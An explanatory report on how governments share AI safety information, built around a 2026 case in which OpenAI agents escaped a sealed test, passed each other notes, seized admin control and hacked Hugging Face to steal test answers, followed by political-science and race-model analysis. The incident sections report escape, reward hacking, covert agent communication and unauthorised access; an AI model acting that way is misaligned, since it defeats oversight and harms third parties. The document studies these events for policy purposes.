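# International cooperation on AI safety: how governments exchange information and how new participants change national policy

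## What governments need to know about AI safety and who can tell them

International cooperation on AI safety is the joint effort of governments to understand and reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, including cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and AI systems that act outside human control. Much of the cooperation so far has been exchanging information. Governments share research findings, test methods, test results, warnings of incidents and statements of intent, either directly or through scientists, companies and international bodies.

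A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the strongest AI models, usually called frontier models. Most of the American companies keep the design of their models secret, as ABC News noted in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A government in Canberra or Brussels therefore depends on what others choose to tell it, and the American and Chinese governments depend on each other for information about each other's laboratories. An accident in the summer of 2026 showed this dependence in practice.

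### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks on its own, broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running the agents to measure how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and had tried to seal the test environment off from the internet. The agents found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might store the test answers, and broke in to get them. In a later technical report, OpenAI dated the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to July 11–13.

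For a week, each company knew only part of what had happened. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and went public on July 16. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent, said it did not know which model was behind it, and added that it had informed law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. It did not start the investigation that led to its own agents until an internal alarm on July 19. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

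There had been earlier signs. In May, agents in training had begun leaving each other notes in a shared software store, and by May 26 an internal team had seen some of this, along with forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking test and said the test did not need to stop. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store. The company closed the holes it knew of and resumed testing on July 7. The people in charge of incident response did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

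What another government needed to know, and who could tell it, changed over the course of the incident. In May and June, it needed to know that agents under test were passing messages and getting out, and only some OpenAI employees could have warned it. In the week after July 13, a government whose agencies used Hugging Face needed to know that their credentials might have been stolen. Hugging Face could provide that warning, and on July 16 it advised its users to replace their credentials. From July 20, governments most needed to know which models had done this, whom else they had reached, and whether it could happen again. OpenAI was the company to ask, but it did not yet have all the answers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions that week because the company was still investigating.

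A government without private contacts at either company would have followed events through public sources. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs an online monitor of AI incidents. Its July 20 entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), describes the attack without naming any developer. Its July 21 entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), names OpenAI, which made its own announcement that day.

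The European Commission did a little better. Its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately of incidents before the news broke, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's Claude models had got into the systems of three companies during similar tests. The Commission cannot have had much advance notice of the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and published on July 21.

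Australia did far worse in a related case. On June 18, an OpenAI agent entered a government portal for health statistics without permission. OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days later, on September 10, in an email to a department's generic address, according to WSVN's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. Australian agencies had not noticed the breach before the email. Ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI in late September. The Commission has an office that supervises AI companies and a law that requires them to report to it. This probably explains some of the difference, though two cases are not enough to establish it.

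### Five kinds of information

Governments want warnings from each other, like the one the Australian government waited for. They also want scientific findings about risk, test methods, test results on particular models, and knowledge of each other's capabilities and intentions. Different people hold each kind of information, and they have different reasons for not sharing it.

Scientific findings spread most easily, because researchers publish them. The agents' behaviour in July was an example of "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Academics and companies had written about this for years. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, on AI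 safety among other topics. The paper also cautions about capability spillover, in which work meant to make AI systems safer also makes them more capable. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as safety research and also made models perform better. A state that believes it is ahead may not want a rival to share in such gains.

Users of AI models have some findings that nobody thinks to ask them for. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Governments learned this from a blog post, although any government planning its cyber defences would want to know it.

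Test methods are the designs of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. Companies and AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, both hold many of them. Sharing a method usually reveals less than sharing a result, because a method need not include anything about a particular company's product. But a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon has to contain some knowledge of biological weapons, and Bucknall and colleagues list the leak of such material among the risks of cooperating with a rival. Test answers also need protection. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face to find the solutions to a test.

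Results on particular models are more sensitive. A company may fear that a bad result will drive away customers, or that a detailed one will help competitors and attackers. Some results still reach governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI (2026) cited that work in its first statement on the intrusion as evidence that such models can increasingly sustain long, complex cyber operations. A foreign government therefore had a fair idea of what one of the two models could do before the intrusion became public. That knowledge may not have helped, because the prototype was responsible for most of the intrusion and OpenAI never meant to release it. Schemes that examine models before release, such as the voluntary American one that Kate Chaney (2026), an Australian member of parliament, describes on her website, could easily miss such a model.

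Incident warnings have to come from the company whose system misbehaved or from the victim, and the most common obstacle may be that neither knows about the incident. OpenAI took about a week to detect what its agents had done to Hugging Face. Some of OpenAI's disclosures came late because it found the activity late, but in other cases it chose not to disclose, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*. OpenAI discovered the Australian breach in August and says it spent the time until September 10 checking the facts, as NDTV Profit reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government Website, Albanese Says*. By late September it had notified dozens of organisations, including some public bodies, and it generally withholds their names, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About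 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. Withholding the names protects the victims, but it also prevents other governments from seeing the pattern across incidents.

The law both encourages and discourages disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with the most capable models to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But what a company discloses can also be used against it. Australia's inquiry will consider criminal charges, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack, as LAist reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient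 and demanded more, while lawyers disputed whether the Act covers these incidents, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the possible fines at up to 3% of yearly sales. OpenAI says that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, as PYMNTS reported.

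Governments find it hardest to learn about each other's capabilities and intentions. Only a few officials and executives know how strong a country's unreleased AI systems are, or whether its leaders would slow down if the other side did, and they have bargaining reasons to distort the answers. President Trump has said repeatedly that the country that leads in AI "wins", and a leader who believes this gains little by admitting a weakness. Even an honest statement helps only if the listener has some reason to believe it. A government can check whether a reported stolen credential matches, but it has no comparable way to check a promise of restraint.

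### How the information travels

The most formal route is official dialogue, in which people speak for their governments. Their statements are taken seriously, so they speak carefully. In unofficial dialogue, often called Track 2, scientists, former officials and other experts meet as individuals. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which issue consensus statements, are an example. Participants can explore ideas that no ministry has approved, but governments are free to ignore them.

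AI safety institutes share information through their own group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (here the Network), whose members test models together. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Allied security agencies also share information. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, jointly warned that AI was changing cyber risk, according to *Senate Two-minute Statement* by the Australian senator Ciccone (2026). Summits bring ministers and company heads together for a few days. United Nations bodies are slower and admit nearly everyone, including states with little or no AI industry.

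Company disclosure is another channel, and almost all the information came through it in the summer of 2026. Outsiders learned about the intrusion mainly from two companies' publications and from private briefings that those companies chose to give. An agreed, standing channel for one government to warn another of a serious event involving AI was still only an idea between the major powers. Washington proposed one to Beijing in September.

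These routes support two kinds of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues call it "coordination" when parties acknowledge shared views, or pursue common goals separately and in parallel, and "collaboration" when they pursue a shared goal jointly. They class the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common intentions, as coordination. A joint testing exercise by the American and British institutes counts as collaboration. The difference matters for information exchange because ministers can sign a statement without telling each other anything new, but two teams can hardly run a joint test without showing each other how they work. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, solved their puzzle on the day they compared credentials.

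Governments have tried both, in a series of meetings that began in 2023:

- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with the United States and China both present.
- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold talks devoted to AI in Geneva.
- **November 2024:** The Network holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
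- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- **May 2026:** Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, meet in Beijing and discuss an official AI dialogue without formalising it.
- **July 2026:** The United Nations opens its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.
- **September 2026:** The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announces that the dialogue with China now exists, days before a planned Trump–Xi summit in Washington, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

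### Two claims about wider participation

The number of participants has grown, and one benefit that advocates of wider talks usually expect from this growth is better information exchange. A new participant, meaning a state, company, scientific group or international body that joins talks it was not part of before, may have facts that no other participant has, as Hugging Face did in July. It may also carry messages between governments that rarely talk to each other. But each additional participant could leak information, and a company or an intelligence agency may share less with a hundred delegations than with two.

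The other expectation is that the information will change national policy. Australia closed its portal, moved the data and opened an inquiry within weeks of OpenAI's email, so a government can act on what an outsider tells it. But Australia was the victim, and the remedy required little of it. It would be much harder to get the United States or China to delay a model, or open a laboratory to inspection, because of something learned from abroad. Talks could greatly improve the flow of information without changing those decisions.

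## Political theory: how a new participant changes what governments know and accept

Long before anyone proposed talks on AI, political scientists studied how outsiders influence governments. Their work describes five ways a new participant could affect a government. An international institution can make information easier to obtain. Experts can change how officials understand a problem. Groups abroad can press a government on behalf of people in that country. States can copy or learn from one another. A third party can carry messages that rivals would not believe from each other.

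All five could improve what governments know. Whether they also change what a government will accept depends heavily on politics at home.

### Institutions and the price of information

Governments often fail to make agreements that would leave all of them better off. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane explains why with an example from the economist George Akerlof. Only the seller of a used car knows whether it is defective, so buyers offer less for every car, and the owners of good cars may refuse to sell. A government likewise has reason to turn down even a fair deal with a better-informed partner. For instance, a government that cannot see inside a foreign AI laboratory will discount even true reassurances about it.

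Keohane's remedy was a "regime", meaning the principles, rules and procedures that states accept in one area of policy, such as trade. Regimes are hard to set up, but once one exists, its members can handle each new issue without renegotiating the basics. The rules give members a standard for judging who keeps promises. Officials who meet regularly talk more frankly than those who exchange formal notes, and a secretariat can supply unbiased information "more or less equally to all members". States without an AI industry would gain most from this, since they have the least information of their own.

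For this to work, some members must have something to contribute. Keohane observed that weak states have strong reasons to join schemes for sharing research, because they gain much and contribute little, but that the schemes fail without strong states. Members also need to be fairly open. He thought that American openness, despite officials' complaints about leaks, let foreigners see for themselves how much support a policy has, an advantage that secretive governments cannot reproduce. A closed government may fail to convince others that it will keep an agreement, even when it is sincere.

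Realists explain international politics mainly by power. As Kydd (2003) summarises their view in *Which Side Are You On?*, powerful outsiders settle disputes with rewards and threats, and a body that only supplies information makes no difference. Keohane's own reservation is narrower but more worrying for AI. Governments most want to know each other's intentions and whether a partner would honour a deal if circumstances turned against it, but a regime's information may not be detailed enough to tell them.

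Some of the most useful information is secret. A government that detects a violation through a spy or a satellite may keep quiet, because publishing the evidence would reveal how the government obtained it. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), argued that an international body can ease this problem if it can analyse and act on sensitive evidence without circulating it. Their best-known case is the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate. After it strengthened its protection of secrets, states gave it more intelligence. The argument extends to companies' commercial secrets, which matter for AI because laboratories own much of the sensitive evidence. However, other members cannot check evidence they do not see. A government that supplies intelligence also chooses which violations the body hears about, which quietly gives well-informed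 states influence.

### Experts, activists and imitation

Easier access to information does little for officials who do not know how to interpret it. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on expert influence, gave the standard account of who helps them do so. An "epistemic community" is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share four things: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Such a network gains influence when officials are uncertain, often only after a crisis has disrupted old habits. Its members can then explain the problem, show how one issue affects another, help a government identify its interests, and draft policies. Their influence lasts if they establish themselves in ministries and international secretariats.

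In that issue, Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credited an American expert community with a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control internationally. The community consisted of several factions with common rivals, which suggests that experts can be effective without agreeing on everything.

Experts need to agree on a good deal to influence policy. Haas warned that where the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, politicians tend to settle the issue on political grounds. He accepted that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve, and that leaders sometimes consult them only to justify a policy they already want. Earlier studies of scientists' effect on American policy had found slight and passing influence at best. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticized most research on the subject for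 looking narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. A researcher who picks a case because experts were prominent in it will tend to overrate their influence.

AI researchers probably meet Haas's conditions on some questions but not others. They broadly agree that reward hacking happens but disagree about how likely it is to lead to a loss of human control, so a minister who wants to ignore one camp can cite the other.

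In *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied people with much less access to officials. In their "boomerang" model, a local group that its own government ignores passes its evidence to allies abroad, who persuade other governments or international bodies to put pressure on that government. They argued that campaigns work best when they concern bodily harm with an obvious culprit, and when the target government needs something from its critics or cares about its reputation. An AI researcher whose own government won't listen could try the same route through a foreign safety institute.

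Those conditions fit AI badly. The gravest harms are still forecasts, and the United States and China are less exposed to outside pressure than almost any other state. Such campaigns also succeeded in an unusual period. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* links their successes, including the treaty banning landmines, to the end of the Cold War, which freed policymakers from constantly balancing East against West. And it is not always clear whom the campaigners represent. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes an "inverse" pattern, in which international organisations that cannot get a policy adopted internationally start the campaign themselves and involve local groups afterwards. A government can more easily dismiss such a campaign as foreign interference.

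Governments watch each other and can change policy without pressure from outsiders. When one country adopts a policy, others often adopt it soon afterwards, which political scientists call policy diffusion. Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett distinguished four reasons for it in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006). Powerful states may force a policy on weaker ones. Governments may also copy a competitor to avoid losing trade or investment, learn from evidence that the policy worked elsewhere, or simply imitate countries they respect.

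A newcomer to AI talks helps governments learn if it brings a record of what its own policy achieved. But competition between governments can spread lax rules as easily as strict ones. It is also hard to show that a rule spread from one government to another. If five governments required companies to report AI incidents in the year after the Hugging Face intrusion, they might have copied each other, or each might have reacted to the intrusion.

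### Which messengers rivals believe

When rivals exchange information, the main problem is getting the other side to believe it. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing to make it. In the basic model, from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender who knows a fact sends a message about it, and a receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The closer their interests are, the more information the message can carry.

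Suppose that the danger of an AI model lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A government wants its level of caution to equal the danger. A foreign institute knows the danger but wants the government's caution to be 0.1 higher than the danger. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. If the government believed exact figures, the institute would inflate them, so exact figures are not credible. The institute can still credibly report whether the danger is below or above 0.3, and the government then sets its caution at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the institute would like caution of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. It prefers the lower response when the danger is below 0.3 and the higher response when the danger is above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie. If the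 institute wanted caution to be 0.25 higher than the danger or more, none of its messages would be informative, and the government would do best to ignore them.

Kydd applied this idea to mediators, asking when a third party can persuade one side that its opponent will fight unless it gets a concession. In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but the leader did not believe it. In 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks, and the Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's proposals. Kydd argues that Haig sympathised with Britain and so had a reason to give the warning even if it were false. Russia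 leaned towards Serbia, and Kydd argues that it would have told Milošević if it had thought NATO was bluffing. He acknowledges a rival account in which the invasion threat was unimportant.

The same problem affects a neutral mediator who cares only about peace. To encourage concessions, such a mediator would tell each side that the other is determined to fight, whether or not this was true, so neither side learns anything from hearing it. Kydd concluded that a government will believe advice to hold back only from a mediator who shares its aims to some extent.

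This is a problem for many of the groups that want to help with AI. An organisation that wants development to slow down has a reason to tell Washington that Beijing would reciprocate, and to tell Beijing the same about Washington, whatever it has found. Governments have similar reason to doubt its warnings about danger. A warning is more convincing from someone who would have preferred to find no danger, such as a company reporting a fault in its own product.

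A trusted mediator still has to find out the truth. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) works through a dispute over something worth 1. Country 1 demands a share, and Country 2 either accepts or fights. A war would cost Country 2 either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only Country 2 knows which. Country 1's cost would be 0.1. Suppose Country 1 would win with probability 0.4, which makes war worth 0.3 to it. It can safely demand 0.5, because even a low-cost opponent would accept. If it demands 0.9, only a high-cost opponent will accept. The larger demand is worth 0.6 on average, halfway between 0.9 and 0.3, so Country 1 makes it despite a 50% risk of war.

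Country 2 could not avoid this by confiding in a go-between, because it would have the same reason to mislead the go-between as to mislead Country 1. A high-cost Country 2 would keep only 0.1 if it told the truth, but 0.5 if it pretended to have low costs. Fey and Ramsay proved more generally that when each side is free to reject a settlement, a go-between who knows only what the parties have told it cannot change the outcome, whatever its own preferences.

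A mediator needs its own source of information. The American official Robert Gates had one during the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, when he shared findings from US intelligence and war games to argue that neither side would gain from fighting. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed a dataset of disputes between states and found that mediators who passed on information without an independent source had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

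Other researchers doubt that mediators need to be biased. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue that democratic mediators can instead be credible because their media are more likely to expose a deception and their governments face consequences for it. Menninga (2023), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, found that balanced mediation made agreement more likely in civil wars between 1989 and 2005, and that the size of this effect depended on the number of mediators. Her finding is compatible with Kydd's if a balanced group includes somebody whom each side trusts. For AI, a mediator's independent source of information seems to matter more than its bias. A safety institute that can test a model itself can add to what the US and Chinese governments tell it, unlike a neutral government that only hosts the meeting.

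### How new information can make an agreement possible

A government that believes the message still has to win approval at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes negotiation as a game each leader plays at two tables. Leaders bargain with each other at one table, and at the other with the legislators, ministries, interest groups and voters at home whose support a deal needs. The agreements that would win this support are the country's "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap. Countries that are not democracies also have win-sets. In Japan in 1930, for instance, the military had a special say over a naval treaty.

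Suppose two countries are negotiating how strict AI safety rules should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Country A's decision-makers would approve anything from 0 to 3, and Country B's anything from 5 to 8, so no rule satisfies both. Then a newcomer that A trusts presents evidence that the strongest models are more dangerous than A's officials had thought. A's decision-makers will now approve anything up to 6, so the two countries can agree on a rule from 5 to 6.

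Evidence can change the range of agreements people will accept because they compare each one with having no agreement. As Putnam pointed out, the less they expect to lose without an agreement, the narrower that range is. Evidence of danger increases the loss they expect. Evidence that A's own safeguards work well would reduce it, and A's range might shrink.

The result also depends on whether the newcomer can veto a deal. Deals at 5–6 remain possible if it has no veto. If it has one and accepts only 0–4, those deals are ruled out again, even though its own evidence made them possible.

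A's negotiator may regret the change of opinion at home. In Putnam's account, the other side can more easily win concessions from a negotiator if it knows that he can accept a wide range of deals. A would do better to insist that 5 was its limit than to admit that it could accept 6. A government may therefore learn something from a newcomer and have good reason to deny it, which makes this kind of influence hard for outsiders to observe.

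Putnam's main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1% of national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States committed to lifting controls on domestic oil prices. In each country, a faction already wanted the policy but was too weak to get it. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to put more pressure on Washington over oil imports. Putnam concluded that the policies would very probably not have changed without the summit, and that foreign pressure would have failed without allies inside each government. One reluctant German convert explained that even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, had supported the plan in the end. Researchers now study this kind of effect in experiments on endorsements.

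Bonn was a favourable case, because the countries were allies and the subject was economics. Putnam expected messages from abroad to persuade less often in military negotiations and between countries without close ties. Foreign pressure can also produce a backlash, especially if the public sees the source as an adversary. A Chinese official warning Americans about American AI would face all of these difficulties, while a Canadian or Japanese official would face fewer.

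Leaders can also refuse a deal that their country would accept. Putnam estimates that perhaps 80% of the American public and Senate in 1919 favoured the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations. The main allies could accept that version, but President Wilson rejected it. If A's president will not go above 4, no deal at 5–6 is possible, whatever the newcomer has shown A's legislature.

### Why larger groups may agree on less

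Talks among dozens of states also face the problem of free riding, which Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a thorough evaluation of a new AI model costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of ten countries. Together they would gain 30, but no country will pay 10 for a benefit of 3, and each hopes the others will pay. The problem gets worse with more countries, because each contribution becomes harder to notice. If one country values the evaluation at 12, that country will pay the whole cost and the rest will benefit for free.

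Unlike many other shared goods, however, information is not depleted by use. Once somebody has paid for the evaluation, an eleventh country can read the results without taking anything from the other ten. Free riding therefore threatens the production of safety information more than its circulation, at least when the results are safe to publish.

Extra participants can also make bargains unstable. Keohane noted that with more than two parties, there may be no agreement that holds. Suppose any two of three states can share a benefit of 90 and leave the third with nothing. If A and B take 45 each, C can offer B 50 and keep 40 for itself. A can then offer C 45, and the offers can continue without end. Some difficulty in renegotiating is useful here because it stops the parties from reopening every deal.

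George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. They called the change that an agreement requires its "depth". In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they argued that starting with a few willing states and admitting others later can produce deeper cooperation than starting with everyone. If five states' strictest acceptable rules are 8, 7, 6, 3 and 2 on the scale used above, a single rule that suits all five cannot exceed 2. The three most willing states could instead set a rule of 6 among themselves and admit the others as they came to accept it.

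Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off depends on the assumption that all states must commit to the same level. If each state can commit to a different level, the three willing states can stay at 6, as in the small agreement, while the others join at 3 and 2.

For AI, this reply is stronger on some subjects than on others. Different commitments work well for incident reporting, since one country's warnings are useful even if its neighbour reports less, but they are a poor fit for limits on dangerous models, because a single permissive country could undo the caution of the rest. The willing states also might not stay at 6 if they feared falling behind, a fear studied using mathematical models of technology races.

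Starting with the most willing states could produce a club of cautious countries without the United States and China. Such a club could set demanding rules, but it would have little of the information that matters, and Keohane's point about missing strong members would apply to it. Summit hosts have mostly preferred declarations that many governments can sign.

### What theory leaves open

Nobody can deduce from this reasoning how far evidence will move a government. Country A's range widened to 6 only because the example assumed it would, and real evidence might move a government to 4 or not at all. Even the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about domestic politics in each other's countries. Putnam acknowledged that his two tables were a metaphor. He wrote that "Metaphors are not theories" and hoped that others would develop his into a formal, algebraic theory.

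Kydd's results and those of Fey and Ramsay are derived mathematically, but they concern bargaining in which each side knows how willing it is to fight and hides it. With AI, even the party with the best access may not know the truth, as happened to OpenAI in July, and those models leave out this difficulty.

The theories also conflict over the same newcomer. Keohane valued a secretariat because it is neutral, but by Kydd's reasoning, governments should distrust that secretariat if it wants an agreement above all else. Which of them is right about a particular body depends on whether it has its own evidence and on what governments believe about its motives, both of which a researcher has to investigate.

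## Mathematical models: when information makes a technology race safer

Mathematical models of technology races give mixed results on whether better information helps cooperation, whereas political theory mostly holds that it does. In these models, states or companies compete to be first with a powerful and dangerous technology, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. A competitor that learns how strong its rival is may become more careful or less careful, depending on what it learns and on the kind of race. The models can show when each happens if their assumptions hold, but they do not predict what a real government would do.

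### A race that the best score always wins

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

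A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the losers each get 1 − η, where η is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins when η = 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when η = 1. When μ is large, capabilities are spread over a wide range, and cutting corners seldom changes who wins because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions.

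Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice, under three conditions. If nobody knows any team's capability, all n teams choose the same safety, μ/(ηn), up to the maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety than weaker ones. If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by η. With a lead of 0.3 and η = 1, for example, the leader chooses 0.3. If it chose more, the second team could win by dropping nearly all its own precautions.

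With η = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance is always the safest condition, but that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams, η = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both capabilities are public. Readers often remember the paper for its broader conclusion that information increases the danger, which does not reflect this difference.

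The paper defends the assumption that competitors don't know their own ability by arguing that it was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Whether or not the assumption was reasonable in 2013, no government can restore that ignorance, so the useful comparison for policy is between private and public information.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, as the table shows, but not when capabilities are private and matter a great deal. With η = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take risks when capabilities are private, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

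### Adding luck to the race

In that model the best score wins for certain, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped it. Two states, i and j, each have a capability x and choose a safety level s. A state's performance is k = x − s, and better performance raises its chance of winning without guaranteeing it:

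P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a matter of pure chance. As m grows, smaller and smaller leads settle the outcome, and in the limit the model becomes the two-team version of the earlier one. State i's expected payoff is

s_i·P(i wins) + (1 − η)·s_j·P(j wins)

Suppose that η = 1, so a state gets nothing unless it wins safely, and that its rival has chosen a safety level of 0.8. Should the state match that level or cut its own to 0.6?

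| Situation | Payoff at safety 0.8 | Payoff at safety 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal capability, m = 10 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Capability lead of 0.5, m = 10 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Equal capability, m = 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

In the top row, matching the rival gives the state a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance that the win is safe, so the payoff is 0.40. Cutting safety to 0.6 puts its performance 0.2 ahead. With m = 10, this raises its chance of winning to 88% and its payoff to about 0.53 (0.88 × 0.6). A state that is already 0.5 ahead has a 99% chance of winning at the higher safety level, so cutting safety would add danger while barely improving its chance of winning. In the bottom row, the outcome depends mostly on luck, and the same cut raises the chance of winning only from 50% to 55%.

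However, the rival will not stay at 0.8. If two equal states with m = 10 keep responding to each other, both end up at a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If one leads by 0.5, the leader settles at about 0.49 and the other at about 0.13, and the chance of disaster falls to 58%. With m = 1, two equal states both choose complete safety.

These cases explain why information about a rival can make a race either safer or more dangerous. A state that learns it is well ahead or far behind may compete less fiercely, while one that learns the race is close may cut safety to get in front. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. With η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information was safer than private information when m was below 6 and more dangerous when m was above 6.

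When capabilities are private, a highly decisive race is dangerous mainly if both states are weak, because a strong state would play safe and win. When capabilities are public, the race is dangerous whenever the two states are close, which happens more often. If capabilities are random, there is a 4% chance that both states fall in the bottom fifth of the range, but a 36% chance that they are within a fifth of the range of each other. As luck becomes more important, a narrow lead is no longer worth much, so states that can see each other's capabilities raise their safety faster than states that can't.

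Emery-Xu and his co-authors associate low decisiveness with new fields and the early stages of research, and high decisiveness with the final stages. On this view, governments should disclose capabilities early and become more guarded as they near the goal. This advice is awkward for anyone setting up a permanent exchange, because officials used to regular disclosure would probably read a sudden silence as a sign that the other side was close to winning.

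The paper illustrates the model with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the United States kept building after it learned it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 fits the model better, because this public demonstration by a close rival sped up the American programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to show how the model works, and the cases do not test it.

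### Sharing safety work

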